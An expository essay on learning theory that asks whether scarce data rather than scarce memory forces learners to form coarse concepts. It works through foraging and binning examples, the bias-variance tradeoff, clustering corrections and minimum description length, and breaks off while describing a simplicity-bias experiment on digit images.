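# Whether finite data, rather than finite memory, forces a learner to abstract

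## What a learner can store and what it has seen

In the study of learning, abstraction means discarding distinctions in order to predict new cases. In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, Genewein and Braun (2013) illustrate it with the concept of a chair. People can see that chairs differ in size, colour and material, but they ignore these differences because none of them matters for sitting down. "Chair" is a coarse concept, a category or rule that treats cases the learner could tell apart as the same. The two standard explanations of why learners form such concepts are that they cannot store everything they have seen, and that they have seen too little to support anything finer. These explanations are easy to confuse because people, and most other observable learners, are short of both memory and experience.

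A learner can have room to store far more cases than it has seen. Suppose a forager describes every mushroom by 20 yes/no features (it has gills, it smells of aniseed, it grows on dead wood) and wants to know which mushrooms are poisonous. These features allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible descriptions. A lookup table with one yes/no answer for each takes up about 131 kilobytes, less than a phone photo, so storage is not a problem. But if the forager has only 1,000 labelled mushrooms, they fill at most 1,000 rows, just under 0.1% of the table, and more than a million rows stay empty. A larger memory would not help. The forager wants to generalize, that is, to predict well on new cases from the same source as the examples, such as other mushrooms from the same woods. The filled rows alone do not determine what to write in the empty ones.

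*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. The learner has tasted six and must guess one of two outcomes for each of the others, so there are four possible pairs of outcomes. Whatever the learner guesses, one pair makes both guesses right, two make one guess right, and one makes both wrong. Averaged over the four pairs, every method of guessing is wrong half the time, including one that always bets against the pattern so far. The same count works for any number of cases. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves that among all the functions that agree with the training data, each possible answer for an unseen case occurs equally often.

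David Wolpert, who published the original theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree, because giving every completion of the table equal weight amounts to assuming in advance that learning is impossible, and they see no good reason to assume that. They do accept the weaker conclusion that a learner that goes from data alone to predictions must have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. For example, a forager who expects mushrooms with the same smell to be equally poisonous has an inductive bias.

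### Short rules and coarse rules

An inductive bias need not favor coarse concepts. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19, also fits and sends 0 to 9.

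A learner who picked that cubic from the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, based on three points, would very likely be overfitting, which means choosing a predictor that does much worse on fresh data than on the training data. The usual advice is to choose from a smaller class, such as the 361 rules of the form ax + b. But another class of 361 rules can be built to include the cubic, and the learner cannot tell from the three points which small class to use, so that choice has to depend on something other than the data.

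The rule f(x) = x is about as short as a rule can be, and it discards nothing, since nineteen different inputs give nineteen different outputs. Another simple function in the same paper rounds a number down to the nearest ten. It sends every input from 0 to 9 to 0 and every input from 10 to 18 to 10, so the exact input is lost. Finding a short rule is therefore different from abstraction in the sense used here, although many writers use one word for both. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) starts from the idea that an abstraction is a compression, often a dramatic one. Its example is the frictionless plane of school physics, which leaves out the positions and velocities of all the atoms. That compression is lossy because those details can't be recovered from the plane, whereas a short rule that reproduces every entry of a table is lossless.

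Yes/no answers make it harder to tell whether a rule abstracts, because any rule with only two answers gives many cases the same answer. The test is which details the rule lets the learner ignore. The rule "poisonous if an odd number of the 20 features are present" is short, but a forager using it has to check every feature, because changing any one of them flips the answer.

The usual measure of shortness is description length, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis, or data, in a code fixed in advance. If the code allows only rules of the form "poisonous if feature k is present", five bits are enough to name one of the 20 features. An arbitrary full table takes 1,048,576 bits. These lengths depend on the code. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the text of *Hamlet* is long when spelled out, shorter as a compressed file, and shorter still as the phrase "Text of Hamlet" for a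 reader who has memorized the play. The code must be fixed in advance because a forager who could choose it after seeing the mushrooms could give any table a one-bit name.

Capacity is also a number of bits, but it describes the learner. It is how much arbitrary information about its training data the learner can store. A notebook with room for 21,000 bits can hold the forager's 1,000 mushrooms, using one bit for each mushroom's 20 features and one for its answer. A neural network's capacity is not the same as its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Researchers measure capacity by training the network on data that no rule could predict. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small networks had to learn random answers drawn from 115 symbols. The amount they stored grew by about 0.78 bits for each extra parameter. This figure describes what those networks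 achieved on the dataset sizes tried and does not establish an upper limit. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that as the amount of ordinary text grew, language models stored less of each passage, and the total stayed constant near the model's capacity.

### Four combinations of memory and data

Either resource can be ample or short, which gives four situations.

| | Data cover every case | Data cover few cases |
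|---|---|---|
| **Memory holds everything** | Discarding distinctions gains nothing | It could pay, by letting examples share |
| **Memory is too small** | It pays, because something has to go | It could pay on either ground |

With plenty of memory and data, the forager fills every row, several times over if the answers are noisy, and reads off the best prediction for each. Merging rows makes its predictions worse unless the rows have the same answer. Still and Bialek make the same point in *How many clusters?* about clustering, which sorts data into groups and uses one representative for each. If the learner knows the probability distribution behind the data, more clusters always allow a more detailed description. No number of clusters is therefore best, and the only reason to stop adding them is the memory needed to store them.

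A learner with too little memory to store everything must choose what to keep. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1950s, specifies the best choice for a fixed number of bits. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the theory as starting from a source that produces cases x with fixed probabilities, and a distortion function d(x, z) that measures how bad it is to have the stored version z in place of x. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest possible value of I(X; Z), the number of bits the stored version preserves about the original, among all codes whose average distortion is at most D. The inverse function gives the least average distortion possible for a given number of bits. A video service faces this trade-off when it lowers the picture quality to keep a film playing on a poor connection.

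Genewein and Braun show how penalizing the use of information can produce a coarse concept. Their decision-maker faces one of two tasks, with equal probability, and knows exactly what reward each action gives in each task. One action gives 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another gives 0 and 1, and a compromise gives 0.7 in both. The decision-maker's reward is reduced by a penalty for the information it uses to tell the tasks apart. When the penalty per unit of information is low, it picks the best action for each task. When the penalty is a hundred times higher, distinguishing the tasks would leave a net reward of about 0.31, so it always takes the compromise and treats the two tasks as one.

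Nobody in that example is short of data, and neither were the networks in *The geometry of efficient codes* (D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo, 2025), which learned to compress simple images into a narrow internal code and reconstruct them. Each image showed two vertical "corridors", each in one of 13 positions, and there were 200,000 images, or nearly 1,200 on average for each of the 169 combinations. Networks allowed about 14 bits per image (10 nats, in the paper's unit) represented every position of both corridors, while those allowed less than half a bit collapsed the images into four prototypes, with each corridor simply on the left or on the right. The limit here is on the bits per image passing through the code, not on everything the learner can store, but it creates the same kind of pressure. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) derives a more general result for a decision-maker with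 finite memory. If its memory grows no faster than the complexity of the world, then in the long run it effectively ignores almost all the states the world could be in, and more experience doesn't change this.

The forager with 1,000 mushrooms and a large notebook is in the opposite position, but ignoring some features could still help by putting more examples behind each prediction. If the forager ignores 14 of the 20 features, the million descriptions fall into 64 groups, with about 16 examples in each on average. Statisticians call this pooling. It helps a lot if the ignored features are irrelevant, but if one of them is what makes a mushroom deadly, the groups mix safe and deadly mushrooms and the notebook's detail is wasted. Still and Bialek argue that a finite sample limits how many clusters the data can resolve, and that finer groups beyond that limit capture sampling noise. Genewein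 and Braun say in passing that small samples limit information "independent of available computational power". Their model penalizes processing and takes the payoffs as known, so sample size plays no part in it.

A learner with too little memory has to lose information, but a learner with too little data does not. The forager can keep all 1,000 records in full and predict each new mushroom from the recorded ones most like it, which pools data without forming categories. It could also look for a short rule that uses every feature. Large neural networks often fit every training example exactly, including the noise, and still predict well. So an explanation based on limited data has to show that the learner must favour coarse hypotheses, not just that it must favour some hypotheses.

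A learner can easily have enough memory for a bounded task; the forager's records come to under three kilobytes. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that an agent inside an environment always has less capacity than the environment, which is a fair objection when the learner's subject is the whole world. Even then, one can ask what limited data would require if memory were unlimited, to see whether limited data or limited memory forces the learner to abstract.

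### Short of both

People belong in the remaining cell of the table. *The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues) lists computation, experience, time and memory as finite resources that abstract representations help an agent manage. The list is reasonable, but it does not establish which shortage explains which feature of human thought. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, treats three limitations separately.

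Limited time restricts the data a person can learn from to well under a million hours of experience. To survive, people had to learn to recognise a tiger without seeing thousands of examples. The language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens of text, which would take over 5,000 years at speaking pace. Limited computation comes from having one brain of fixed power, and Griffiths argues that this leads people to break problems into subgoals. Limited communication comes from being unable to copy the contents of one brain into another, and he connects it with teaching, language and the slow accumulation of culture.

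His example for computation is the Rubik's cube. Computers have found solutions of at most 20 moves from any starting position, which Griffiths describes as a gigantic lookup table without much structure. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet, with intermediate goals such as finishing one side. These methods treat vast numbers of positions alike. The full solution is available but far too large for a person to memorize, so scarce data cannot be the reason for this abstraction.

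Scarce data can be a reason to keep detail. Nagy, Orbán and Wu, in *Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory*, object that rate-distortion theory assumes the learner already knows the regularities of its environment. They describe someone learning to make coffee in a stovetop pot who decides early on that the water's starting temperature is irrelevant and stops remembering it. When cold water later makes the coffee terrible, the person has no records that would reveal the cause. A small memory cannot solve this by tracking every possible explanation, since four variables already allow 543 causal structures. A learner with few examples does not yet know which details matter, so it does well to store them all if it can, even if it ignores most of them when predicting.

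Griffiths derives a need for good inductive biases from limited data, but not a need for coarse categories. A preference for coarse categories is only one inductive bias among many. Suppose a learner, like the forager with the large notebook, forgets nothing and has seen a thousand cases out of a million. Does it need coarse concepts to predict the rest, or only some preference among the hypotheses that fit?

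## Why few examples favour coarse categories

With 64 groups of about 16 mushrooms, the forager can judge a new mushroom by the share of its group that is poisonous, but a share estimated from 16 mushrooms has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. Using three features instead of six leaves 8 groups of about 125, which cuts the standard error to at most 4.5 points but mixes more kinds of mushroom in each group. Statisticians call the error from too few examples in each category estimation error, and the error from categories that are too broad approximation error.

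If we measure mistakes by their square, the two errors simply add up. Let f be the true average outcome for some case and g the learner's prediction, which depends on the sample it happened to see. Averaged over many possible samples,

E[(g − f)²] = (E[g] − f)² + Var(g).

The squared bias, (E[g] − f)², measures how far the average prediction is from f. The variance, Var(g), measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Broader categories usually raise the bias and lower the variance, which is called the bias-variance tradeoff.

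### A worked example

A learner sees n inputs evenly spaced between 0 and 1. For each input x, it observes the true value f(x) = x plus random noise of variance 1. It divides the interval into k equal bins and predicts, for any x, the average of the outcomes in x's bin.

Even without noise, this learner would predict the midpoint of the bin for every x in it. The true values are spread evenly around the midpoint, and their average squared distance from it is the squared width of the bin divided by 12, or 1/(12k²). This is the approximation error. Each bin holds n/k examples, and averaging them divides the noise variance by n/k, which leaves an estimation error of k/n. The total is therefore about

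1/(12k²) + k/n.

With 6,000 examples, it comes out as follows.

| Bins (k) | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.0002 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.0003 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.000008 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 6,000 | almost 0 | 1 | 1 |

With one example per bin, the learner repeats the noise. With 6,000 examples, using ten bins instead makes the error 400 times smaller. The best number of bins k for n examples is where the derivative of the error, −1/(6k³) + 1/n, equals zero, which gives k = (n/6)^(1/3). That is 2 bins for 48 examples, 10 for 6,000 and 100 for 6,000,000. The number of examples per bin also rises, from 24 to 600 to 60,000. *Pointwise convergence of purely random partition estimators* (2026) gives the general condition for binned averages to converge on the truth, which is that the bins must shrink towards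 zero width while the number of examples in each grows without limit.

This calculation doesn't involve memory. The learner with 6,000 bins stores every outcome, which takes about 24 kilobytes at four bytes each, yet its predictions are by far the worst in the table. Binning does save storage because k averages replace n observations, as Neumeyer, Rabe and Trabs (2025) point out in *Asymptotic confidence bands for the histogram regression estimator*. But ten bins would still be best if storage were unlimited. A memory limit matters only when it is tighter than the limit set by the data. A learner with room for just ten averages predicts no worse for it at n = 6,000. At n = 6,000,000, its error is about 0.00084 instead of the 0.000025 possible with more bins, and its coarse bins are due to limited memory only in this second case.

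If the target has slope a and the noise has variance σ², the best number of bins is (a²n/(6σ²))^(1/3), so noisier data call for broader bins and steeper targets for narrower ones. Mohlin (2014), in *Optimal categorization*, finds the same pattern for categories in general, and also that the best categories are smaller where examples are denser. So finer distinctions are more useful among common things than among rare ones. Al-Najjar and Pai (2014), in *Coarse decision making and overfitting*, model people who could use finer decision rules but choose coarser ones to guard against overfitting. How coarse their rules are depends mainly on the amount of data.

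Most things have more than one feature, which makes the shortage of data much worse. Neumeyer and colleagues consider p features and a target whose value changes by at most a constant times d^α between two points a distance d apart. Here α is at most 1, and a smaller α allows a rougher target. Up to logarithms, the best number of cells grows as n^(p/(2α+p)). With one feature and α = 1, this is the cube root from the worked example. With 20 measured features, such as cap width and stem length, the exponent rises to 20/22, but the cells have to cover all 20 features, so each feature gets only about n^(1/22) intervals. For a million examples, ignoring constants, that is 1.9, slightly too few to split every feature into high and low.

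### How many clusters a data set can resolve

In the worked example the inputs already lie in order along a line, so the learner only has to choose how finely to divide the line. Still and Bialek consider a learner that has to form the groups itself. It has some observations v of each object x, and it sorts the objects into N_c clusters so that knowing an object's cluster c reduces uncertainty about v as much as possible. The mutual information I(c;v) measures this reduction in bits.

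A finite sample makes I(c;v) look larger than it is. For example, two fair coins tossed ten times each might come up heads four times and seven times. A learner that put them in separate clusters would think that the cluster helps to predict the tosses, when it does not. Still and Bialek calculate the average size of this illusion and subtract it. If each object belongs to exactly one cluster, the corrected information is, to leading order,

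I_corr(c;v) = I_emp(c;v) − K_v N_c / (2N ln 2),

where I_emp is the information computed from the sample, K_v is the number of different values v can take, and N is the total number of observations.

I_emp keeps rising as the learner adds clusters, but it should rise more and more slowly, while the correction grows in proportion to their number. I_corr therefore reaches a peak or a plateau, and the number of clusters there is the largest that the data can support. The correction subtracts the same amount for each cluster, much as description length penalizes each detail of a hypothesis. With 100 possible values and 5,000 observations, a new cluster has to add more than 0.014 bits to I_emp to raise I_corr. With 250,000 observations, the threshold falls to 0.0003 bits.

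They tested this on 50 artificial objects whose observations came from five normal distributions with the same mean and different variances. The corrected curve peaked at five clusters with 10,000 observations or more, and at four with 5,000. In a harder test, with few observations and heavily overlapping distributions, the method always found fewer clusters than there were.

They also tried points scattered around a ring, which have no true number of clusters. The learner grouped 50 vertical slices of the ring by the heights of the points in them. The best number of clusters grew roughly as N^(2/3) for N up to a few thousand points, then levelled off at about 25. Because the ring is symmetrical, each slice on the left has the same distribution of heights as one on the right, so 25 clusters can keep all the information the slices give about height.

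The formula is an approximation for samples large enough that the estimated probabilities are close to the true ones. Still and Bialek could not guarantee that the full series of corrections converges, although the leading term was surprisingly accurate in their numerical experiments. The result also requires a variable to predict. When they applied the same correction to rate-distortion theory, which aims only to reproduce x, they found no peak and so no best number of clusters.

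*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) reaches a related conclusion without relying on overfitting. It studies the prior (the weights given to hypotheses before any data arrive) that would teach an experimenter the most from a finite experiment. That prior gives weight only to a restricted part of the original parameter range, and so selects a simpler theory.

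### When a coarser description gives better decisions

*Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) applies the tradeoff to an agent that has to act. Each action brings a reward between 0 and R_max and leads to a new state. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ is less than 1. A state abstraction h assigns each state to a group, and the agent pools its experience of each group as if the group were a single state. It uses this pooled experience to estimate the rewards and the chances of moving from group to group, then follows the plan that is best according to these estimates. The loss is the most that this plan falls short of the best possible plan from any starting state.

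Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ)² × (Appr + Estm),

Appr = ε_R + γ R_max ε_T / (2(1 − γ)),

Estm = R_max/(1 − γ) × √( ln(2|h(S)||A|/δ) / (2n_h) ).

Here ε_R is the largest gap between the true reward in a state and the average reward in its group, and ε_T is the corresponding gap for the chances of moving to each group. |h(S)| is the number of groups, |A| is the number of actions, and n_h is the smallest number of records for any combination of group and action. Appr doesn't depend on the data. Estm shrinks as n_h grows, and merging states raises n_h, so the coarser description has the better guarantee whenever merging lowers Estm by more than it raises Appr.

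As an example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, there are two actions and the confidence level is 95%. No plan can earn more than 10 in total, so a guarantee is informative only if it puts the loss below 10. Ignoring approximation error and assuming evenly spread records, an agent that keeps 1,000 states apart needs about 450 million records to get such a guarantee, while one that merges them into 10 groups needs about 2.7 million. These are worst-case guarantees, so the ratio of about 170 is more meaningful than the totals. Bad groups also weaken the guarantee sharply, because at γ = 0.9 the formula multiplies Appr by 200. A reward gap of 0.05 inside one group is enough to bring the bound on the loss to 10.

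In practice nobody knows ε_R and ε_T, so Jiang and colleagues give a test for choosing between a coarse description and a finer one that subdivides its groups. The agent estimates the value of each action using the coarse description, then updates these values once using the data sorted into the finer groups. If any value changes by at least twice the estimation error of the finer description, the agent switches to the finer one, and otherwise it keeps the coarse one. Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss bound for this choice is within a factor of order 1/(1 − γ) of the bound for the better description. Given a longer series of descriptions, the agent starts with the coarsest and works towards the finest. The test does not help the agent invent descriptions, so someone must supply ones that subdivide one another.

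Jiang and colleagues write that "we need abstractions in the first place primarily because the data is insufficient". Their theorem supports this for an agent that learns about each group separately. As data accumulate, Estm goes to zero and finer descriptions generally do better. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018), which splits the error into similar terms for agents that learn from a simulated environment, also recommends adding abstract states as data accumulate.

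In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) make the stronger claim that a small, finite set of abstract states is necessary for generalizing to larger tasks. They extend the analysis to environments with infinitely many states, such as an endless grid on which an agent searches for a goal and hears only "warm" or "cold" after each move. The agent could treat every history of moves and signals as a separate situation, but it needs only eight abstract states, one for each pattern of movement. Mustakim and Lehnert argue that an agent can visit only finitely many situations in finite time, and they let its behaviour in unvisited situations be arbitrary. That assumption excludes an agent that extends a rule to new situations, so the argument shows that an agent needs some way to generalize, but not that it needs a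 small set of categories.

### Where the argument weakens

The tradeoff gives a sensible middle value for the number of bins because neighbouring inputs have similar outcomes. Suppose instead that there are 100 separate cases and a coin toss decided whether the true value of each is 0 or 1, so that neighbours have nothing in common. The learner sees r examples of each case, again with noise of variance 1, and groups the cases into blocks of m neighbours. Its average squared error is

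1/4 − (1/m)(1/4 − 1/r).

When r is below 4, putting all 100 cases in one block gives the lowest error, but that error is still above the 0.25 the learner would get by always answering one half. When r is above 4, keeping every case separate is best. No intermediate grain is ever the sole best choice, so the learner goes straight from one category to 100 when it passes 400 examples.

Less extreme jumps are also a problem. In the formula from Neumeyer and colleagues, as α approaches 0 the best number of cells grows almost as fast as the number of examples, and the error hardly falls. *Regression estimation from an individual stable sequence* (2007) gives a binning method that works if the learner knows in advance a bound on the target's total variation (the sum of all its rises and falls). It also proves that no method succeeds for every target with 0/1 outcomes if the learner knows only that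 the variation is finite. The setting is demanding because the data are a fixed sequence whose averages converge, not independent random draws. In this setting, the learner can't find out from the data alone how fine its bins should be.

Without noise, the worked example has no estimation error. The remaining error is 1/(12k²), so the best choice is one bin per example, which reduces the error to about two billionths at n = 6,000. The learner is still pooling in one sense, because each example stands in for all the unseen inputs in its bin. If it uses 12,000 bins, half of them are empty. *Data-driven calibration of penalties for least-squares regression* (2008) rules out such partitions because the data do not determine a prediction for an empty cell. If the learner answers 0 in the empty bins, its average squared error is about 0.17. So with clean data the learner no longer needs to average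 several examples, but it must still extend what it has seen to inputs it hasn't.

The tradeoff determines how many categories to use, but not which cases belong together. Suppose the true values of the 100 cases alternate between 0 and 1, and the learner has one noisy example of each case. With the same data and number of categories, its error is 0.27 if it splits the cases into left and right halves, but 0.02 if it splits them into odd and even positions.

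Neumeyer and colleagues simulated a milder version of this. They took 800 noisy observations of a surface defined on a square and nearly symmetrical around one corner, then averaged them within 36 cells, which were either small squares or segments of rings. At the lowest noise level, the largest error anywhere on the surface averaged 1.19 with the squares and 0.90 with the ring segments. At the highest noise level, the errors were about equal, at 3.18 and 3.24.

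More data do not always correct for a poorly chosen clustering objective. *Demystifying Information-Theoretic Clustering* (2013) argues that methods that choose clusters by mutual information alone tend to divide data into equal-sized groups, ignoring any natural structure, as they learn more about the underlying distribution. It attributes the earlier successes of these methods to temporary effects of estimating information from small samples.

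Despite these cases, a learner with few or noisy examples has to pool them, and where similar cases have similar outcomes, the best categories get finer as n grows. But these calculations only compare one set of categories with another. Neumeyer and colleagues also tried pooling without cells, giving nearby examples more weight than distant ones. When this method chose from the data how widely to average, its largest error at the highest noise level was 1.75 on average, well below either set of cells. With a fixed width, it was 4.48, worse than the cells.

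## How the shortest description changes as data grow

The calculations for bins, clusters and state groups each needed their own error formula, and each compared one set of categories with another. Minimum description length (MDL) measures everything in bits, so it can compare any rules with each other or with having no rule. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in a 1978 paper, *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*. Grünwald and Roos (2019) write in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. Any regularity in the data lets a learner describe them more briefly, so finding a shorter description amounts to finding a regularity.

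### Codes and probabilities

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s in no particular order, so it can be compressed to about 72% of its length.

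Random sequences can rarely be compressed much because there are too few short descriptions for them all. There are 2^n sequences of n binary digits, but only 2^m descriptions exactly m bits long. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on a run of coin tosses is below one in a million, whatever code the learner fixed in advance. A large saving is therefore good evidence that the data contain a real pattern.

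The scarcity of short code words ties code lengths to probabilities. Take a code that writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. No code word is the beginning of another, so a reader can split 01011 into a, b and c without separators. Every code with this property satisfies the Kraft inequality, meaning that the sum of 2^(−L(z)) over all items z is at most 1, where L(z) is the length of the code word for z. Here the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The quantities 2^(−L(z)) therefore behave like probabilities. Conversely, any probabilities P(z) yield such a code in which z takes −log₂ P(z) bits, rounded up to a whole number. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

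Code lengths correspond to probabilities for hypotheses as well as data. If a learner's code uses 100 bits to describe a rule, the learner has in effect given that rule a prior weight of 2^(−100), so choosing a code for hypotheses is the same as choosing a prior.

Grünwald and Roos explain why MDL resists overfitting. A large enough family of hypotheses always contains one that fits the data. MDL instead represents the whole family by a single probability distribution over possible data sets. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so a family that spreads them over every possible data set assigns little probability to the one that occurred.

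### The two-part code

Rissanen's original method describes the data in two steps. The learner picks the hypothesis H that minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help. If H gives probabilities for the labels, L(D|H) is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the labels that occurred. The inputs cost the same under every hypothesis, so a learner that only wants to predict labels can leave them out of the sum.

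Suppose half the forager's mushrooms are poisonous. Without a rule, each label takes 1 bit to encode. With a rule that is right 89% of the time, a correctly predicted label takes 0.17 bits and a wrongly predicted one takes 3.2, an average of 0.5 bits per label. With a rule that is right 98.7% of the time, the average is 0.1 bits.

The forager also has to state the rule, for example by naming the features that matter and giving an answer for every combination of them. The coarse rule uses six of the 20 features, so it takes 64 bits for the answers and about 20 to name the features. The fine rule uses ten, so it takes 1,024 bits for the answers and about 22 to name the features. Rounded up to leave room for stating the error rate, the coarse rule takes 100 bits and the fine rule 1,100. The total for n labels is then n bits with no rule, 100 + 0.5n with the coarse rule and 1,100 + 0.1n with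 the fine rule.

| Labels (n) | No rule | Coarse rule | Fine rule | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 1,110 | No rule |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,120 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | Coarse rule |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,350 | 1,350 | Tie |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,100 | Fine rule |

With fewer than 200 labels, the shortest description is a plain list. At n = 100, the coarse rule would save 50 bits on the labels but take 100 bits to state. The forager has 100 records but no concept of a poisonous mushroom, and can only guess whether the next one is poisonous. So scarce data alone do not justify abstraction, because the learner also needs enough examples for the first rule to save more bits than it takes to state.

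The coarse rule is best between 200 and 2,500 labels, and the fine rule is best after that. Both changes happen because the forager has collected more mushrooms. Memory plays no part, since even 2,500 raw labels take up only about 313 bytes.

This middle range exists only because the coarse rule is short relative to the bits it saves. If it took more than about 611 bits to state, instead of 100, it would never give the shortest description, and the forager would go straight from the list to the fine rule at about 1,222 labels. The same kind of jump occurred with the 100 unrelated cases in the previous section. If the four extra features have no bearing on poison, the fine rule leaves as many bits per label as the coarse one, so it never gives a shorter description and the middle range has no upper end.

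Whether MDL favors coarse concepts depends on the code used to state the rules. The forager's coarse rules are short only because this code lists answers, and each added feature doubles the list. A code suited to odd-number rules, like the one that made the forager check every feature, needs only 20 bits to say which features count. If the woods followed such a rule, the forager would adopt it after little more than 20 labels.

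This dependence is why Grünwald treats L(H) as the weak point of the two-part method. Later versions of MDL remove much of the freedom to choose a code by using one that treats all the hypotheses in a family as equally as possible. For a well-behaved family with k adjustable numbers, and n much larger than k, this adds about (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant to the description. Each adjustable number therefore adds about 5 bits at a thousand examples and 10 bits at a million. The number of bits saved by drawing a real distinction grows in proportion to n, so it eventually exceeds the number added. But someone still has to divide the hypotheses into families, and Grünwald concedes that different divisions can be equally justified and lead to different conclusions from small samples. He thinks every method that chooses both a family and a member of it has this problem.

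Grünwald argues that preferring simple hypotheses can make sense even in a complicated world, because MDL is a strategy for small samples and does not claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Suppose the data follow y = eˣ plus noise, and the learner can choose only among polynomials, none of which is exactly right. With few points, MDL chooses a low degree. As n grows, it chooses higher degrees, and its polynomials get arbitrarily close to the true curve. But Grünwald and Langford found classification problems in which a version of MDL that assumes nothing about the noise keeps overfitting, choosing overly complex rules however much data it gets.

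### Predicting each label from the earlier ones

The prequential ("predictive sequential") code makes it clearer why description length matters even to a learner with room to store everything. This code has no separate part for the hypothesis. The learner predicts the first label, sees it, updates, predicts the second, and so on. Each label takes −log₂ p bits to encode, where p is the probability the learner gave that label before seeing it.

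Suppose the forager ignores all the features and just tracks how common poison is. After m mushrooms, of which m₁ were poisonous, Grünwald and Roos suggest predicting poison with probability (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1). If the first four mushrooms are all poisonous, the predictions are 0.5, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.875, and the labels take 1, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.19 bits to encode, for a total of 1.87 bits instead of 4. Without the added ½, the forager would be certain of poison after a single poisonous mushroom, and the first safe one would take infinitely many bits to encode.

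Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence, so every probability distribution over data sets is also a strategy for predicting them one item at a time. The description's length is the total prediction loss, so a short description means the learner predicted labels well before seeing them. This is useful whether or not storage is scarce. A guarantee about the next label requires the further assumptions behind Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds.

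Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* how the same code works for a neural network. Alice wants to send a list of labels to Bob. Both have the inputs, the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Alice encodes the first block using the untrained network's predictions, Bob decodes it, and both train their networks on it. They now have identical, slightly better networks, which they use for the next block. By the end Bob has the trained network, although Alice never sent any of its parameters.

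Encoding the labels this way takes more bits than using the final network from the start would. Yang and colleagues call the difference the regret, and it corresponds to L(H) in the two-part code. By this measure, a rule is simple if a learner picks it up from few examples, and complex if the learner makes many poor predictions, which lengthen the code, before learning it.

### Colour, shape and watermark

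Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether trained networks switch between rules at the sample sizes that this arithmetic predicts. They start from the two-part code and average it over possible training sets. For a predictor p, the expected total is

L(p) + n × (H* + D(p)).

Here H* is the number of bits per label that would remain even if the learner knew the true probabilities. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that p costs because its probabilities differ from the true ones, a quantity known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Since H* is the same for every predictor, the best choice minimizes L(p) + n × D(p). Each predictor is a straight line on a graph against n. It starts at the cost of stating the rule and rises at a rate set by its inaccuracy. A simple rule and a complex but more accurate one cross at

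n = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

For the forager's two rules this gives (1,100 − 100)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 2,500.

The test used images of handwritten digits, and the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. Marty and colleagues added two cues besides the digit's shape. They coloured the digits red or green and assigned each image to one of two "environments". In one environment red went with the higher digits and green with the lower ones, and in the other the colours were reversed. They also replaced the rightmost column of pixels with a random pattern, or watermark, from a bank specific to the image's environment.

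In one experiment, a quarter of the images came from one environment and the rest from the other, with no informative watermark. Colour alone predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, leaving about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while shape determined the label completely. Colour is much easier to learn, so the theory predicts that small samples favour colour and larger ones favour shape.

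In another experiment the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless for predicting the label. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape could be right only 85% of the time. But a network that memorized all 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each environment, could work out which environment an image came from and so how to read its colour. Colour would then give every label exactly, including the flipped ones. Shape is the coarse rule here, since it treats all the watermarks as the same. It should give the shortest description only until there are enough data that memorizing the patterns saves more bits on the labels than it takes to store them.

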